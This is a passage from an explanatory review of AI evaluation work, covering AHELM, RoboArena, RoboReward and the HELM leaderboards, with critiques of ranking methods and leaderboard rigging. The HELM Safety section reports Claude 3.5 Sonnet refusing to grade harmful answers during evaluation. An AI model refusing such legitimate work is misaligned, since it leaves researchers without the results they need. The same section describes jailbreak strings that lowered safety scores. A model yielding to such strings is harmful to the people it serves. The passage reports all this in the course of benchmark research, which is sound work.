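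GPT-4o also judged the open-ended answers. The team chose a text model partly to avoid having an audio model grade itself. But GPT-4o was the language model in all three transcript systems, so it graded its own answers when it judged those systems. This affected only a few datasets and probably does not explain the systems' high overall rank. On 197 answers that people also scored, GPT-4o matched the human score exactly 50.8% of the time and came within one point 83.8% of the time. That may be good enough for comparing averages, but not for relying on any single score.

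In its fairness tests, *AHELM* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed women's speech significantly better than men's on one dataset, while several other Gemini models did better with men on another. With 17 systems and more than one statistical test for each, a few such differences would appear by chance.

### Comparing robots across laboratories

Robots are harder to test because two laboratories can rarely recreate the same conditions. Lighting, camera angles and even supposedly identical robot arms differ. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead let evaluators choose any task and setting, as long as they compared two robot policies under the same conditions. A policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Lee was one of three core contributors and helped design the system, run the evaluations and write the paper.

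A central server picks two policies at random without revealing which they are. The evaluator arranges objects, types an instruction and runs both policies from closely matching starting positions. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice. The first study included 612 such comparisons of seven policies at seven universities, all using the same model of robot arm.

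A standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to chess ratings. It gives each policy a skill θ and assumes

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This ignores the task. If a task is so easy that both policies almost always succeed, a comparison says little about which is better. The team therefore sorted comparisons into hidden task types *t* and used

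P(A beats B) = Σ ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t))

Here ν_t is how common a task type is, τ_t is its difficulty, and ψ adjusts for a policy being unusually good or bad at that type. The two σ terms are the chances that A and B complete the task. If these are 0.7 and 0.4, A wins with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. On an easy task where both are 0.95, A wins with probability of only about 0.05. An algorithm estimates these numbers from the evaluators' choices, without anyone labelling the tasks.

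To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts, and the team ranked all seven by average progress. RoboArena's ranking matched this fuller one better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The ranking method that accounted for task types did best.

This result is encouraging, but the comparison favours RoboArena because the fuller ranking used the same tasks and settings as RoboArena's own comparisons, and the conventional test did not. The ranking model is also complicated for the amount of data it uses. With the default of 60 task types, it has more than 500 adjustable numbers for 612 comparisons, so it relies on a mathematical penalty to keep many of those numbers small.

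Asking for a preference as well as a score proved useful, since the two disagreed in 11% of comparisons. This was often because both policies made the same progress but one moved more smoothly or decisively. The policies were fairly reliable at picking things up and putting them down, but they struggled with tools, cloth and instructions with several steps, and the best one moved even when told to do nothing.

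Atreya and colleagues had not tested whether dishonest evaluators could distort the ranking. Their method also makes it hard to isolate the effect of one change, such as a new camera angle. The project continued to grow. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), an entry in a commercial data catalogue, lists 10,783 attempts as of 17 July 2026.

### Can a model judge a robot?

RoboArena and much of reinforcement learning on real robots depend on people watching the robots. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, using a score, or reward, given after each attempt. *RoboReward* tested whether vision-language models could provide that score from a video.

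The team began in simulation, where policies learned faster from a model that scored progress than from one that only reported success or failure. A scale from 1 to 5 worked about as well as a continuous one. More accurate scoring models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83, which gave the team a reason to measure accuracy on recorded videos before trying anything on a robot.

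Most public robot videos show successes, so the team created failures from them. It kept some videos whole and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot had failed to "clean the pot on the stove". It also cut successful videos short. Together with real failures from RoboArena, this produced 45,072 training examples and a test set of 2,831. The team used the training examples to adapt two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba.

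The test covers 22 models. The main measure is the average distance between a model's score and the correct one, so lower is better:

| Model | Error on all data | Error on RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
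| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Without the artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, although its error on RoboArena videos hardly changed.

GPT-5 mini's second place is less convincing because the team used the model to help create and check the artificial examples. Only one person reviewed each test example, discarding those with wrong scores, and that reviewer could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning. On the RoboArena videos, which people had originally scored, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen model. The RoboReward models also had an advantage, since they had trained on examples made the same way as the test.

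The trial on a real robot is therefore important evidence. A robot arm practised two tasks, with rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model. Before practice, it moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of attempts and opened a drawer in 10%. Human rewards raised these rates to 75% and 90%, RoboReward's to 50% and 80%, and Gemini's to 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and the team did not try GPT-5 mini, the closest rival on the benchmark.

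Some of Gemini's mistakes were basic. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer shut, and two out of five to one that opened it. Such errors would only distort a ranking in an ordinary benchmark, but in reinforcement learning they can also teach the robot to repeat the failure.

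## Leaderboards, criticism and the end of new evaluations, 2023–2026

While Lee extended HELM to images, audio and robots, the Stanford team moved on from its original text leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their benchmark results. The team renamed the 2022 version HELM Classic and published a series of smaller leaderboards, including HELM Lite, Safety, Capabilities, Long Context and Arabic.

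| Leaderboard | Published | What it tests | Lee a named author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic | November 2022 | 16 core scenarios, seven metrics | Yes |
| HELM Lite | December 2023 | General ability, ten scenarios | Yes |
| HELM Safety | November 2024 | Harmful or biased answers, five tests | No |
| HELM Capabilities | March 2025 | Harder tests of general ability, five scenarios | Unclear |
| HELM Long Context | September 2025 | Very long inputs, five tasks | No |
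| HELM Arabic | December 2025 | Arabic, seven tests | No |

### One metric instead of seven

HELM Classic was thorough but expensive to run. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) reduced it to a test of ability and ranked models on accuracy alone. Lee was one of its six authors.

HELM's developers stopped altering inputs to measure robustness and fairness, because those scores had mostly tracked accuracy in 2022. They dropped calibration because many newer commercial models did not provide probabilities for their answers. They used one set of solved examples instead of three, removed a costly search task, and added medical exams, legal questions and translation.

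The case for dropping robustness is weaker than the case for dropping calibration. The 2022 study found large exceptions to the pattern, including one on NarrativeQA. HELM Lite still includes that test, but a similar drop in accuracy would now go unnoticed.

Chat models were also hard to score because they tended to give long answers that the software could not match to the reference, so the team added a general instruction to copy the format of the examples. GPT-4 ranked first. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse, which Liang and colleagues attributed to its following instructions less well. They defended the strict scoring by arguing that format matters when another program has to read the output.

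### A separate table for safety

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) restored part of what HELM Lite had left out. It tested 24 models, reusing BBQ, the test of social stereotypes from the 2022 study, and adding four collections of prompts. Three contain mainly harmful requests. The fourth, XSTest, also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, to catch models that refuse too much.

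HELM Safety replaces the 2022 toxicity detector with two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which judge whether an answer is harmful, and averages their scores. These models can catch harmful advice that is politely worded. But both were among the 24 models on the leaderboard, so each helped grade its own answers.

Finding a model to judge the answers was hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best safety score, graded only 72.8% of one model's answers to HarmBench, the hardest test, largely because it refused to grade harmful text. GPT-4o graded all of the same answers.

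Kaiyom and colleagues stressed that a high score does not mean a model is safe. They gave nine models a version of HarmBench with added strings of text designed to defeat safety training, and scores fell by an average of 25.9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score dropped from 0.633 to 0.281.

The ordinary tests soon became too easy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists October 2025 results for six leading models. All six scored at least 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of blunt harmful requests, and at least 0.96 on Anthropic's collection of attacks. The research group Stanford AIMS classes both tests as saturated in its catalogue entries *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*, meaning that they no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Scores on HarmBench still varied widely, from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5.

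Parts of the seven-metric design survived, but on separate leaderboards. HELM Lite and HELM Safety use different tests, so they cannot show the trade-offs within a single use case that the original team wanted to reveal.

### Counting wins or averaging scores

HELM Classic and HELM Lite rank models by mean win rate. On each scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats. The mean win rate averages this over all scenarios:

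Mean win rate = average over scenarios of (other models beaten ÷ number of other models)

Liang and colleagues chose it because scenarios use different metrics, and they thought it dubious to average, say, a translation score with the share of exam questions answered correctly. They also named its main drawback, which is that the result depends on which other models are in the table. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

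| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – | 0.11 | 0.45 |

With only two models, A leads because it wins two of the three scenarios. Adding C and D puts B ahead, because both beat A on the third scenario but lose to B on all three. A's and B's scores have not changed, and neither C nor D is close to winning. A win by 0.01 also counts as much as a win by 0.40.

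Stanford CRFM switched to the mean score for HELM Capabilities in March 2025 because results under the previous method depended on the other models and were sensitive to tiny differences. HELM Safety had already used an average. HELM Capabilities tested 22 models on general knowledge, graduate-level science, following instructions, dialogue and competition mathematics. To average all five, the team converted the dialogue scores from a 1–10 scale to a 0–1 scale. However, a 0.1 increase in a judge's dialogue score still does not mean the same as solving another 10% of the maths problems.

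The mean score has another weakness. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to include in a model's training data for that model to rank first. They used HELM's results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and assumed that training on a subject would give a model a perfect score on that subject without changing its scores on the others. They cite HELM Capabilities as the work of Xu and others, which leaves Lee's part in it, if any, uncertain.

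A typical model needed to cheat on 16 subjects under the mean score and on 44.5, the midpoint between two models, under mean win rate. On another benchmark, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the figures were 13 and 22.

Suppose a model scores 60% in each of 57 subjects and the leader averages 70%. The total gap is 57 × 0.10 = 5.7. Raising one subject to a perfect score adds 0.4, so perfect scores in 15 subjects close the gap. Under mean win rate, a model gains nothing more from a subject once it has passed every rival there, so the developer has to cheat on many more subjects.

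This does not show that HELM was wrong to switch. Gordienko and colleagues accept that mean win rate depends on which models are in the table. Their assumptions also favour cheating, since in practice training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and can harm other results. They did not test HELM Capabilities, which has only five scenarios. Mean score is easier to interpret, but mean win rate is harder to rig, so a leaderboard could sensibly publish both.

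### How much the order meant

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, a 2023 study by Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues at IBM, had already cast doubt on HELM's rankings. Testing one model could require more than $10,000 or 4,000 hours of processor time, so the team reanalysed HELM's results for 37 models on the 16 core scenarios to find out how much of that was necessary.

To imitate other benchmarks that the HELM team could reasonably have built, Perlitz and colleagues 1,000 times drew 16 scenarios at random from the original 16, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranking. The order of two models at the top reversed in about 22% of cases. Counting each of the 40 underlying datasets separately, instead of grouping them into scenarios, reduced this to 14%. Removing a low-ranked model could also change the leader, as in the example above. They concluded that "discussing the top model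 is pointless" on HELM as it then stood.

The broader order was much more stable. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking, and even one four-hundredth was enough to sort models into the right small groups. Neighbouring models often swapped places however many questions the team used. Readers could therefore trust HELM to distinguish a strong model from a mediocre one, but not to show which of the top two was better.

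Perlitz and colleagues recommended saving money by cutting questions and keeping scenarios. They also designed a method that spends most of its effort on telling the best models apart, and cut computation by up to 200 times with little change to the ranking. HELM's software now includes it. In June 2025 Stanford CRFM added a second method, which works like an adaptive school test. It estimates each question's difficulty from earlier models' answers and assumes

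P(correct answer) = σ(model's ability − question's difficulty)

with σ as in RoboArena's ranking formula. The software can then choose the questions that reveal most about a new model. The researchers fitted this formula to 183 models and over 78,000 questions.

The leaderboards went partly against the IBM team's advice. HELM Lite limited each scenario to 1,000 questions, but it also had fewer scenarios than HELM Classic, and HELM Capabilities had fewer still. Perlitz and colleagues found that reliability dropped sharply as they removed scenarios. They measured this for mean win rate, so their figures do not apply directly to HELM Capabilities, but a ranking based on five scenarios is still likely to depend heavily on which five the team chose.

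Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, criticized averages of any kind, arguing that they can hide a serious weakness, and ranked models by their worst result instead. On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten scenarios, the five best models by mean score and the five best by worst result had no model in common, and one model moved 21 places. On HELM Capabilities, the two top-five lists shared four models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored only 0.28 in competition mathematics.

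The HELM Lite result is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because Gilda and Gilda compared their ranking with one by mean score, whereas HELM Lite's official ranking uses mean win rate. Their ranking also uses each model's lowest score, which may be its translation score. Translation is scored on a different scale from the other tasks, and even a leading model scored only 0.26, so their method could amount to ranking models by translation alone.

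Gilda and Gilda recommend using the worst result mainly where failure in one area undermines success in another. Failure at translation hardly undermines success at school mathematics, but the recommendation fits safety better. Grok-4 averaged 0.84 on HELM Safety despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench, and someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know about the lower score.

Liang and colleagues warned against reading too much into HELM's rankings, or those of any benchmark, and said that results might differ with the reader's use case. Results in their own table varied by task. GPT-4 came first overall, but Yi 34B, a much smaller model, was best at questions about stories, and Llama 2 70B was best at answering search queries from memory.

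### Learning from the scoreboard

Publishing a score for each scenario helps people with different needs, but it also gives developers more information to exploit. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) showed how a system could climb a leaderboard without getting better at anything.

The researchers took two existing models that made different mistakes and built thousands of "routers", each of which sent every question to one model or the other at random. Some routers scored well by luck, and the researchers combined these by majority vote into a final router. They then tested it on questions they had held back, and called it a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones.

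The team compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the attacker saw only an overall score, and only when a router set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier router had done at least as well on all of them and better on one. Each attack on HELM used 32,768 routers, and they repeated it 250 times.

| Leaderboard | False winners, overall score only | False winners, score on each task |
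|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |

No final router came first on the new questions in any trial.

The mathematics supports the same conclusion. The number of test questions needed for reliable results grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of tasks is fixed, but it can grow with the square root if there are enough tasks. For 32,768 submissions, the base-2 logarithm is 15 and the square root is about 181, so the difference can be large, though the exact requirement also depends on other constants.

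These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. An honest developer would not submit 32,768 random systems, but anyone can run HELM privately as often as they like, and a dishonest developer could train on the published questions. Small gains on a HELM leaderboard are more convincing if they also appear on questions the developer has never seen.

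### Long documents, Arabic and reasoning models

The later leaderboards covered narrower subjects. For *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia worked with the luxury-goods company LVMH to test models on inputs of up to about 128,000 words. The tasks included answering questions about a novel and finding one fact among more than a thousand documents. The hardest task required a model to repeat a specific item from a long conversation, such as the sixth riddle about cars, and the best score was only 0.256.

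GPT-4.1 led with a mean score of 0.588. The next three models scored 0.530, 0.527 and 0.525, but with 100 questions per task, those gaps are too small to mean much. The ranking was very close to the one on HELM Capabilities, with a correlation of 0.90. The results therefore told readers little new about which model to prefer, but they showed that all the models struggled with a task that a simple program could do.

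Stanford's launch post for HELM had called for equal conditions, but these became difficult to maintain with reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer. For *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) turned this "thinking" off where they could and excluded models in which it could not be turned off.

This rule made conditions more equal, but it left out some models that people might want to use and tested others without extended reasoning, an important ability. The leaderboard can therefore show which models do best without such reasoning, but not which available model is best at Arabic. Not all HELM leaderboards followed the rule. HELM Capabilities prompted models to reason step by step on two of its tests, and HELM Safety included DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The Arabic leaderboard could instead have let every model reason and reported the time or cost alongside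 its score, much as HELM Classic reported efficiency.

There was also a possible conflict of interest, because the company Arabic.AI helped to produce the leaderboard and its LLM-X model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. That is not evidence of favouritism, and the team published every prompt and response so that others could check. Such checks matter because the first version had a bug that left out passages some questions referred to. Mai and colleagues reported the error on 3 June 2026 and said that correcting it had changed some scores slightly.

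### Maintenance mode

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The maintainers will no longer add features to the software or evaluations to the leaderboards. The code and existing results remain public, and volunteers will fix significant bugs when they have time. The project still accepts code for well-known models and tests, so users can evaluate a new model themselves, but its results will not appear on the official leaderboards.

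The policy gives no reason for the change. It mentions a lack of "bandwidth" only to explain why the maintainers can no longer support research collaborations. A shortage of people or money could plausibly explain the rest, but Stanford CRFM does not say so.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* promised a "living benchmark". The team largely kept that promise for about three and a half years, though mostly by launching new leaderboards rather than updating the original with all seven metrics. The official tables are now a historical record, but they are still useful for research. The studies by Gilda and Gilda and by Allouah and Duchi both appeared after HELM entered maintenance mode and relied on its published results.

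The software will probably work for a good while, but Stanford CRFM warns that tests that rely on outside companies' services may break as those services change or companies withdraw old models. It advises users to check that a test still works before relying on it, and suggests other evaluation software for anyone who needs active support.
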